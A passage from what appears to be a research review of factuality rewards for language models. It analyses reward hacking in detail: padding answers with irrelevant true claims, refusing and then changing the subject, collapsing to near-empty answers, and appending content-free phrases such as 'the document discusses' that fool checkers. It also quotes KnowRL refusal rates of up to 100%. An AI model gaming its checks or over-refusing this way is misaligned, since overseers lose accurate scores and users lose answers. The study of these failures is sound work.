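The same arithmetic applies when the source is supplied, because both kinds of reward use the share of claims that the evidence supports. An answer consisting of one safe claim scores 1 in either case, and neither calculation includes the question. The size of the effects may differ, though. A model that answers from memory often doesn't know the answer, so it has more reason to refuse or change the subject than a model that has the answer in its input. It also can't take the easiest shortcut, which is to copy from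 the source. The web supports true statements on almost any subject, while a supplied source supports only statements about what it covers, so a long report supports more off-topic claims than a short news story.

### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

The experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* separates these shortcuts best. The researchers used a version of GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to reason before writing long answers to factual questions. A tool called VeriScore split each answer into claims, searched Google for evidence on each one, and had a language model judge whether the evidence supported it. With *F* for the number of supported claims and *T* for the number of all claims, the reward was

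$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer beats reference}\right]$$

The fraction is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The logarithm rewards detail, though each further claim adds less than the one before. The last term adds μ if the untrained model, used as a judge, picks the answer over a reference answer it generated for the same question. An answer in the wrong format receives −1 instead.

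The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred a model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
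| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but its answers had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged them. They were full of true but general statements (see the section on vague claims). Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision by about six points and raised the win rate by more than 17 points.

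The relevance term has to prevent answers that are detailed and precise but barely address the question. In an early run, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It wrote that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law that told the user almost nothing about Wildes. Similarly, a model given the Lucca story as its source could answer a question about damage in Lucca with the story's facts about the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila.

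The relevance term only partly works because of the relative sizes of the reward terms. If an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the precision term from 30/41 to 40/51, a gain of 0.05. Beating the reference adds 0.1, so the padding still raises the expected reward unless it cuts the chance of winning that comparison by more than about 50 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, the detail term adds almost another 0.03, which raises that threshold to about 80 points. This fits the last row of the table, where the win rate drops below 50% again.

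The experiment gives less evidence about brevity. The paper reports that optimizing only for factuality led to much shorter answers, but in the table, the model trained only for precision wrote more supported claims than the untrained model. The 1 added to the denominator may explain this increase. An answer with a single correct claim scores 1 under ordinary precision but 0.5 here, while ten correct claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. An answer with the untrained model's average claim counts already scores about 0.5, so cutting it to one correct claim would gain nothing. As Amatya, Setty and colleagues point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the added 1 favours longer answers at any fixed precision.

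The fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning did reduce detail. In that stage, the researchers trained the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose to 55.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The fine-tuning also taught the model a new reasoning format, so selecting for precision may not be the only reason detail fell.

The win rate is a rough measure of relevance. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, won 68% of comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart although its precision was 13 points lower, so GPT-4o can choose the less accurate of two answers. No human raters took part, because checking a long answer by hand costs an estimated $4. The researchers therefore relied on their own reading of the outputs to link low win rates to irrelevant claims.

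### Preference pairs of equal length

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* also tested a remedy for brevity in preference training. When a model answers the same question several times, the more precise answers tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements. A model trained to prefer them can learn to write less rather than to avoid mistakes.

The researchers therefore matched the pairs on length. From ten answers to each question, they took the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. If no pair qualified, they dropped the question. They then trained the model with DPO on the remaining pairs, of which there were about 3,700.

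Precision rose to 67.8%, almost as high as with the precision and relevance reward, and the answers contained slightly more supported claims than the untrained model's (25.7 compared with 23.5). But GPT-4o preferred them in only 37.8% of comparisons. Answers of equal length can differ in relevance, and the selection did not favour the more relevant one. The win rate was 48.3% on requests for biographies and 30.1% on a set of especially hard questions, perhaps because almost any fact about a person's life belongs in a biography. The paper reports no run with unmatched pairs, so the benefit of matching is unknown.

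### Five methods on a common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B with each of five published methods for improving factuality, then tested the resulting models on the same questions. The method above is one of the five, and they call it FactGRPO. To measure relevance, they had a language model remove the claims that did not address the request, then recalculated precision. The table shows precision before and after this filter.

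| Method | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Precision on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% |

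No method clearly beat the untrained model overall. Only two gains over it were statistically significant, both on biographies after filtering. FAITH's precision rose because its answers made almost no claims. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, but a small change in how Amatya and colleagues calculated that score made the gain no longer significant.

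**Irrelevant claims.** For methods that give long answers, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests. These figures are upper limits because the filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, and among the claims they agreed on, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

Amatya and colleagues present FactGRPO as a case of reward hacking, noting that 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. However, this was the low end of the range for methods that answer at length, which was 36% to 46%. The filter also reduced FactGRPO's precision less than the untrained model's on biographies, though more on general requests. These results show that VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims, but they are weak evidence that training on the reward produced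 those claims.

The training may have changed so little because Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward stayed flat. In a test closer to the original set-up, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original paper. They had predicted a much smaller gain than the original paper's, and say that the run tests a tenth of the training, not the method. The run therefore doesn't refute the published improvement, and a longer one might have produced more irrelevant claims as well as higher precision.

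The choice of evidence also affected the comparison. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, which is closer to checking against a supplied source, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but significantly above it with Wikipedia.

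FAITH's answers to biography requests averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Its designers built it around short questions with known answers, but they present it as a general method. Its reward accepts an answer that forms part of the correct one, so a fragment can earn full credit. However, the collapse in length probably came from the supervised stage, which trained the model on short answers, rather than from the reward. Answers had already shrunk to three words in that stage, and reinforcement learning left the length unchanged.

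Precision alone would rank FAITH first on biographies. Amatya and colleagues therefore also report recall, defined as the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. With *K* = 20, an answer with one supported claim and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The harmonic mean of the two is about 0.10, compared with 0.44 for an answer with 10 supported claims out of 25. FAITH's average recall was 0.019.

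This measure detects very short answers well, but its target number of claims, *K*, is arbitrary. VeriScore sets *K* to the median across the models being compared, so adding or removing a model changes every model's score. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the combined score of identical answers changed by more than 0.1. The measure also gives an irrelevant supported claim the same credit as a relevant one, unless a filter removes the irrelevant claim first.

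### How refusals raise the score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one claim each, and the evidence supports 60 of them. After training, it refuses 50 of the questions, and the evidence supports 45 of the remaining 50 answers. The model has withheld 35 unsupported answers and 15 supported ones. Whether its score improves depends on how the metric treats refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Score before | Score after |
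|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 90% |
| Count them as supported | 60% | 95% |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 45% |

KnowRL measured accuracy only on the questions that the model tried to answer, which left refusals out of the denominator. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 short, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and confirmed the published improvement, with accuracy by this measure rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of refusals had risen from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

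KnowRL's reward gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever *p* is below two-thirds. On questions as hard as SimpleQA's, refusing is almost always the better choice. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, refusals reached 97% to 100%. In a fifth, which combined a preparatory supervised stage with a lower learning rate, they stayed near 0.2%. The correctness reward was the same in every run, so the same incentive to refuse may have no visible effect under one training set-up and make the model refuse almost every question under another.

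Public benchmarks show the same distortion on a smaller scale. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,104 factual questions that they had to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got 16.0% of the total right, while GPT-5.1 declined 11.3% and got 43.2% right. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate, at 49.6% to 48.7%.

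A refusal can also count as supported. In the earlier experiment with a copy penalty, the checker must have accepted most of the refusals that training produced. The same can happen when the checker is a prompted language model. One of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues used exempts greetings, opinions and disclaimers from needing support, and a response passes if every claim in it is either supported or exempt. An answer that consists only of a disclaimer would therefore pass.

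Claim-based rewards such as FactGRPO's treat a refusal differently. "I don't know" contains no verifiable claims, so *F*, *T* and the precision term are all zero. However, a model can still get a high reward by refusing and then changing the subject. Amatya and colleagues give an example from a run without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, named a few famous ones and apologised again. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. It would have been 0 for a plain refusal and 0.24 for an invented biography with 5 supported claims out of 20. Even if the relevance term had been active, it could have added only 0.1 to the reward for a more honest answer.

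Answers without claims cause a similar problem in evaluation. For the same responses to general requests, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when Amatya and colleagues scored such answers as zero and 78.1% when they left them out.

Counting every refusal as a failure removes the reward for refusing, but a refusal then scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that is unsure may as well guess. Cheng and colleagues note this problem with ordinary accuracy.

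### When the source lacks the answer

Sometimes a refusal is the only faithful answer. If a user asks what time the Lucca earthquake struck, the model should reply that the story gives no time, even if it could supply the time from other news reports. In a test of memory, by contrast, the model should give the answer if it can.

If a score counts every refusal as a failure, this reply rates no better than "just before dawn". If it counts every refusal as supported, the false reply that the story gives no magnitude also passes. To tell a correct refusal from a false one, the checker has to verify whether the requested information is missing from the source.

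Refusals are difficult to check for checkers that divide a source into chunks. Taking the highest score from any chunk, as AlignScore does, suits ordinary claims. But "the document gives no time" is true only if no chunk gives the time. A checker that counts the time's absence from one chunk as support could accept the refusal even though the next chunk answers the question. This follows from how such checkers combine scores, and is worth testing before using one to train a model that can refuse.

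A reward could avoid the problem if the developer knew in advance which questions the source answers, because refusals could then earn credit only on the others. The training set would need both kinds of question, since a model that always refuses would score perfectly if no question had an answer, and a model that never refuses would lose nothing if every question had one. Partial answers would need separate treatment. If a user asked when the Lucca earthquake struck and how far away it was felt, the best reply would say that the story gives no time but that people felt the earthquake in Milan and Florence.

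### FACTS Grounding's eligibility rule

Jacovi and colleagues' FACTS Grounding benchmark includes only requests that the document can answer. An outright refusal is therefore always a mistake, and the benchmark can't show whether a model refuses when it should. It does test whether a response addresses the request at all.

Language models first judge whether each response is eligible, meaning that it sufficiently addresses the user's request. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate even if the document fully supports it. In one example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a research report. The response is that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but has some challenges. The report supports all of this, but the response is ineligible because it gives none of the report's specific points.

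In the original version, three judges voted, and a response was ineligible only if all three rejected it. This lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The small effect could mean that few responses failed to address the request, but the judges may also have missed many that did. On 450 responses with human labels, the judges were right 67% to 70% of the time, while giving every response the more common label would have been right 67% of the time. Requiring all three judges to reject a response made the rule even more lenient.

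The current version, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, keeps the same requests and eligibility rule but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The best score in the original version was 83.6%, but scores from the two versions can't be compared because the judges changed. Cheng and colleagues publish only final scores for this test, so it isn't clear how much of a low score like o3's comes from ineligible responses and how much from unsupported claims.

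The rule sets a minimum, and a response gains nothing by going beyond it. As with a strict training filter, extra detail only adds risk, because one unsupported claim fails the whole response. A model trained on this score would learn to write the shortest response that the judges accept as an answer.

Another test in the same suite, on questions about images, measures completeness more directly. Human annotators listed the essential facts for each question, and a response has to cover most of them and avoid contradictions. GPT-5.1 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 3 Pro (65.0% of responses to 57.3%), but Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4% to 58.3%) and led on the combined measure (46.1% to 41.8%). A score based only on contradictions would have ranked GPT-5.1 first.

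## Inputs that mislead the checker

Copying, vagueness, brevity and refusal can all raise a support score even when every verdict is correct. Checkers also make mistakes, many of which follow patterns that an optimiser could learn. One of the best-known patterns is treating shared words as evidence of entailment. The false sentence about a home "built for inspection", which all five NLI models in the 2019 reranking study accepted, fits this pattern.

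### Shortcuts in NLI models

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three rules that an NLI model could follow without understanding either sentence. The last column of the table shows how many examples fit each rule and how many break it in MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs.

| Rule | What the model assumes | Example of a wrong conclusion | MNLI pairs that fit / break the rule |
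|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A text entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A text entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | A text entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 1,004 / 58 |

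About half of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can handle these cases with a separate rule about "not" and still treat overlap as entailment everywhere else.

To test whether models follow these rules, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates. The rules give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI scored almost perfectly on the first half. On the second, where guessing would score 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. BERT, the best of them, scored 84% on the MNLI test set but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

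Crowd workers also found the test hard, with an average accuracy of 76%, but they did equally well on both halves. Nearly all of the models' mistakes were accepting claims that the premise didn't support. In a reward, this is more dangerous than rejecting supported claims, because a policy can earn credit for false claims.

Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of 8%, removed most of the errors. But when McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data, the improvement didn't always carry over to those types. BERT scored 0% on valid conclusions from passive sentences after training that included only invalid conclusions from them, apparently because it had learned to reject them all.

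Some shortcuts don't involve the source. SNLI, an older NLI collection, asked crowd workers to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence for each image caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that saw only the workers' sentences. It guessed the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Entailed sentences tended to be short and to use general words such as "animal", "some" and "at least", while words such as "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction. One of the best NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the classifier guessed correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

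A checker that has learned these habits would give higher scores to short, general sentences without negation, regardless of the source. Short, general sentences are also easier to support, so a policy would have an incentive to write them even with a perfect checker, and this bias would strengthen that incentive.

Data made specially for checkers has the same problem. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa to label summary sentences without seeing the documents. It got 82% right on the artificial errors used to train FactCC, 78% on a collection called DocNLI, and 69% on their own data. Guessing would score between 50% and 54%. NLI examples written by language models contain similar clues, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). In SNLI, negation remains an especially strong clue. In *Product-of-Experts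 Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only the hypotheses had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions and 0.58 for entailments.

### Early tests of summarization checkers

In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) ran similar tests on six checkers used for summarization. They altered claims in four ways: replacing a word with its antonym, editing a number or date, replacing a name, and deleting a clause or phrase. Applying each change to six sets of claims gave 24 test sets. The table shows the checkers' accuracy on claims taken from the source documents.

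| Checker | Unaltered | Antonym | Number | Name | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 92.9% | 12.4% | 23.4% | 31.7% | 93.6% |
| FactCC | 72.5% | 34.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| FactCC, with altered claims added to its training data | 77.1% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 87.7% | 80.0% |

Every claim in the antonym set is false, so RoBERTa's 12.4% means it accepted about 88% of them. It had accepted about 93% of the same sentences before the antonyms were substituted. Changing one word, such as "start" to "end", still leaves a sentence with very high overlap with the source.

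The test overstates the everyday error rate, because summarisers rarely copy a sentence and reverse one word. It measures a weakness that ordinary test data seldom exposes. Adding about 35,000 altered claims to FactCC's training data fixed most of this weakness (last row), although the test used the same kinds of alteration as the added data.

Utama and colleagues also found the overlap problem in real summaries. They sorted human-labelled summary sentences by how much of each was copied from the source. A checker trained on MNLI and FactCC's artificial errors did little better than chance on sentences with an overlap of about 0.9, mostly because it accepted false ones.

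In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) tested whether metric scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries and scored the results with ten metrics. None of the metrics used NLI; they relied on question answering, missing-word prediction or similarity to another text. Some scores rose as errors were added. On XSum, a measure of single-word overlap rose from 10.76 with one error to 10.92 with three when the errors didn't involve names. The question-answering metric FEQA was much more sensitive to errors in names, for which it fell from 23.2 to 15.8, than to other errors, for which it fell only from 26.9 to 26.1.

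### Phrases that raise the score

These tests made true claims false and counted how often the checkers detected the errors. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether adding text with no factual content could raise a summary's score. Their study, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, covered six metrics: QuestEval, which uses question answering; SummaC-Conv, an NLI method; UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained as checkers; and a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini for a score.

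One study first tested how much six metrics depend on surface features. A small classifier predicted human verdicts from features such as shared word pairs, shared names and the relative lengths of summary and source. All six metrics did best on the summaries that this classifier classified correctly with high confidence, and worse on those it got wrong.

Another experiment compared real corrections with harmless edits. Human editors had corrected a set of unfaithful summaries with as few changes as possible, and GPT-4 rewrote the uncorrected summaries in ways intended to preserve their meaning. The purpose-trained checkers and the prompted model scored the corrected summaries higher, but QuestEval and SummaC-Conv showed no clear increase. SummaC-Conv and the purpose-trained checkers also gave much higher scores when the rewrite only added an irrelevant sentence from the source. In many cases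 this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

Ramprasad and Wallace searched for phrases that raise scores by taking the top fifth of summaries according to each metric and finding word pairs that were unusually common in them. The top 100 pairs in the pooled results included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary agreed with the document, and varied its wording slightly for each metric.

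On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases by themselves scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones.

### How averaging hides an error

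Part of this gain is simple arithmetic. If a summary has *n* sentences with an average score of *s*, and an added sentence scores *p*, the average rises by

$$\frac{p - s}{n + 1}$$

An added sentence therefore raises the score most when the summary is short and has a low score. With *s* = 0.33 and *p* = 0.93, the gain is 0.30 for a one-sentence summary but only 0.05 for an eleven-sentence one.

The table shows four examples that Ramprasad and Wallace selected to illustrate the effect, so they aren't typical. The last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the average of the two separate scores.

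| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the whole increase comes from averaging. The doubtful sentence can still score low, but the phrase's high score raises the average. Padding with trivially true claims works the same way, except that those claims are scored correctly, while here the checker gives 0.98 to a sentence fragment that makes no claim.

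Averaging doesn't fully explain the other two results. In the AlignScore example, the original claim is that the PlayStation 4 went on sale in the UK on November 29, 2013. The score rises from 0.33 to 0.76 when the added sentence is a statement that the summary entails the document's information. If the added sentence still scores 0.93, the original claim must now score about 0.59, although its content hasn't changed. The added wording may have affected how the metric processed or divided the text, but the published scores don't show how.

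Scoring an output by its lowest-scoring sentence instead of the average would remove the dilution. It wouldn't correct the checker's error on the phrase, so an output consisting only of that phrase would still score well.

### Newer checkers

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless-edit test on science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. Their six metrics included Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the checker that Pham and colleagues used as a training reward. MiniCheck's scores changed very little under most edits. UniEval's scores changed under most of them, and AlignScore's dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries.

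Even the MiniCheck model had trouble with negation that preserved the meaning, especially in legal texts, as did the smaller version that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. For example, a metric could lower a summary's score when it is reworded from saying that someone "mistakenly believed" their test was on a certain day to saying that they "did not realize" it was not on that day. In these cases the metric rejects good text rather than accepting bad text, but this still affects training, because a policy would get a higher reward by avoiding negative sentences, including those it needs to report what a source denies.

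Stable scores also don't prove that a checker is accurate, since a checker that gave every summary 0.8 would pass all these harmless-edit tests. Mujahid and colleagues didn't insert errors or repeat the test with content-free phrases, so it isn't known whether the newer MiniCheck model still overrates such phrases.

### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

The added phrases barely changed the prompted language model's scores. It was also the best of Ramprasad and Wallace's six metrics at telling corrections from harmless edits. But it sometimes scored claims by whether they were true instead of whether the source supported them.

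One experiment used pairs of documents derived from Wikipedia. One document in each pair was accurate, and the other had been deliberately changed to make a false claim appear true. A true summary and a false summary were both scored against each document, and the altered document supported the false summary.

With accurate documents, GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases. With altered documents, it did so in 3.1% of cases, and the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller. This is a much smaller failure than the inflated scores of the other metrics, but it would matter more for a reward used on fiction, recent news or disputed claims, where a source often conflicts with what the model learned in training.

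The effect can be far larger when the judge sees only a short reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 language models to grade against the answer supplied. GPT-4o's accuracy in grading responses to science questions fell from 98.5% with correct reference answers to 49.8% with random replacements of the same general type. A judge that rejected every response would have scored 50%, and the models' most common mistake was to reject a response that matched the replacement.

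The replacement answers were absurd, which may have been part of the problem. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1%. When the replacement matched a model's own answer, the model graded about as accurately as with the original, so the models could follow the procedure. Larger models weren't reliably better, and more detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem.

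Some newer models did much better. On the random replacements, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the version that doesn't. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the bias may grow in the most advanced models, based on how much conflicting text disrupted GPT-5.2's own answers, but it didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge. Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence about judging, though it doesn't cover long source documents.

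If used as a training reward, a judge with this bias would reward the policy for including memorised facts that are missing from the source and penalise it for faithfully reporting surprising claims. Both errors would teach the policy to rely less on the source. Roit and colleagues suspected that their NLI checker had the same bias.

### Whether trained policies find these inputs

Researchers designed most of the inputs above to expose a weakness. A policy in training finds a weakness only if it happens to write something that earns too much reward. There is clear evidence that this happens with language-model judges.

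In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering one case by accident while training a model on reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B judging each response against a reference answer. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained little more than stock introductions to a solution, but the judge kept marking them as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 less than 1%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt made the problem much less severe. Entailment checkers usually don't see the question, so they may be less vulnerable to this failure.

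A second case comes from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents. When its automatic verifier was used as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the language-model judge to accept failed attempts. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

Policies also exploit wrong verdicts on text that looks normal. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases from their rubric experiments where the training judge gave credit that three stronger models all rejected. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated or only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the share of new credit that the stronger models rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters).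 A source checker could make each of these mistakes, for instance by accepting a sentence when the source supports only half of it.

However, none of these judges compared a text with a source document. Pham and colleagues' experiment is still the closest one with a source checker, and its policies mostly found shortcuts that the checker correctly accepted. The human ratings in Roit and colleagues' experiment show that a policy can keep errors that its checker misses, but the checker had missed many of the same kinds of error before training began.

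There is direct evidence that policies exploit wrong verdicts from language-model judges, and that several source checkers overrate content-free phrases. These studies don't show a policy learning to add such phrases to satisfy a source checker. One possible reason is that copying and brevity are easier to find, because the starting model already often copies sentences and gives short answers.

The type of checker may also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, describes a comparison in which a policy exploited a verifier that writes out its verdict but not one that directly outputs a score. AlignScore and most NLI models also output scores directly. But this is a single comparison, and a different policy might exploit a checker that this one did not.

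### The objection that these inputs are unnatural

Defenders of the metrics can reply that nobody writes summaries ending in "the document discusses", so a checker's verdict on such text is weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary summaries. They can add that a checker trained on ordinary summaries can't be expected to handle every input.

Ramprasad and Wallace answer that developers present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary. Another answer is that they found the words in real summaries that the metrics had scored highly. "The document discusses" is an ordinary way to begin a summary and is strange only as a complete sentence. Likewise, the stock phrases in Zhao and colleagues' failed run are normal ways to begin a solution.

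The objection is partly valid when the checker only measures a fixed model's output. If that model adds a misleading phrase once in 100,000 answers, the effect on its average score is negligible, and when the best of eight candidates is chosen, the phrase will almost never be in any of them.

Reinforcement learning can make the phrase much more common. Suppose the phrase raises an answer's score from 0.33 to 0.76, as in the AlignScore example, and training uses a KL penalty of 0.04, the strength in Pham and colleagues' experiments. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the probability of the answer with the phrase, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(0.43/0.04), or about 47,000. A policy that initially added the phrase to one in 100,000 answers would end up adding it to about a third.

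That is the theoretical optimum, and training may never reach it. In a run with 300,000 graded answers, the phrase would appear about three times at its original rate, which may be too few for the policy to learn from. If it started at a rate of one in a thousand, it would appear about 300 times, and each success would make the next more likely. Misleading phrases that resemble normal writing are therefore a greater risk than bizarre ones, because a policy is more likely to try them.

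A checker that withstands deliberate attacks may still fail in training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a reward model that resisted attacks designed using its own gradients, which show how to change an input to raise its score. A policy later exploited the same model during reinforcement learning.

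## Rewards that resist gaming, and how to test them

A better checker would remove some misleading inputs, but a model could still score well by copying or writing almost nothing. Pham and colleagues therefore kept the checker and changed the reward. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), modifies GRPO to score each sentence separately and reward only those the model wrote itself.

### How Authored-Sentence Credit works

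The policy writes eight answers to each question, and every sentence goes through three tests:

1. **Copying.** A sentence gets no credit if its copy share is at least one half.
2. **Vacuity.** The checker compares the sentence with the question alone. If it accepts the sentence without seeing the passages, the sentence gets no credit.
3. **Support.** The checker compares the sentence with the passages and returns a probability *p* that they support it. The credit is

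$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln \kappa}\right)$$

With the threshold κ at 0.5, this equals 1 + log₂ *p* for any probability above the threshold. A sentence with a probability of 0.5 gets 0, one with 0.6 gets 0.26, and one with 0.9 gets 0.85. An ordinary support score would count the last two equally.

ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but for single sentences, comparing each one with all the sentences in all eight answers.

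Suppose the policy writes only two answers to the question "What happened in the earthquake near Lucca?" The checker accepts every sentence except the last, and gives each of the three grounded sentences a probability of 0.9.

| Answer | Sentence | Kind | Credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck north of the Italian city of Lucca. | Copied | 0 | +1 | −1 |
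| A | An earthquake happened near Lucca. | Vacuous | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| A | Residents of Milan noticed the shaking. | Grounded | 0.85 | +1 | +1 |
| B | Early reports mentioned no injuries. | Grounded | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| B | The tremor also reached Florence. | Grounded | 0.85 | −1 | +1 |
| B | It struck just before dawn. | Unsupported | 0 | −1 | −1 |

GRPO encourages every sentence in answer A and discourages every sentence in answer B, because B contains an unsupported sentence. ASC encourages the three grounded sentences wherever they appear. Pham and colleagues show the same pattern in an answer that Qwen3.5-9B wrote to an ELI5 question. GRPO gave the answer's copied, vacuous and grounded sentences +0.5 each, while ASC gave them −1, −1 and +1.

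### What the method guarantees

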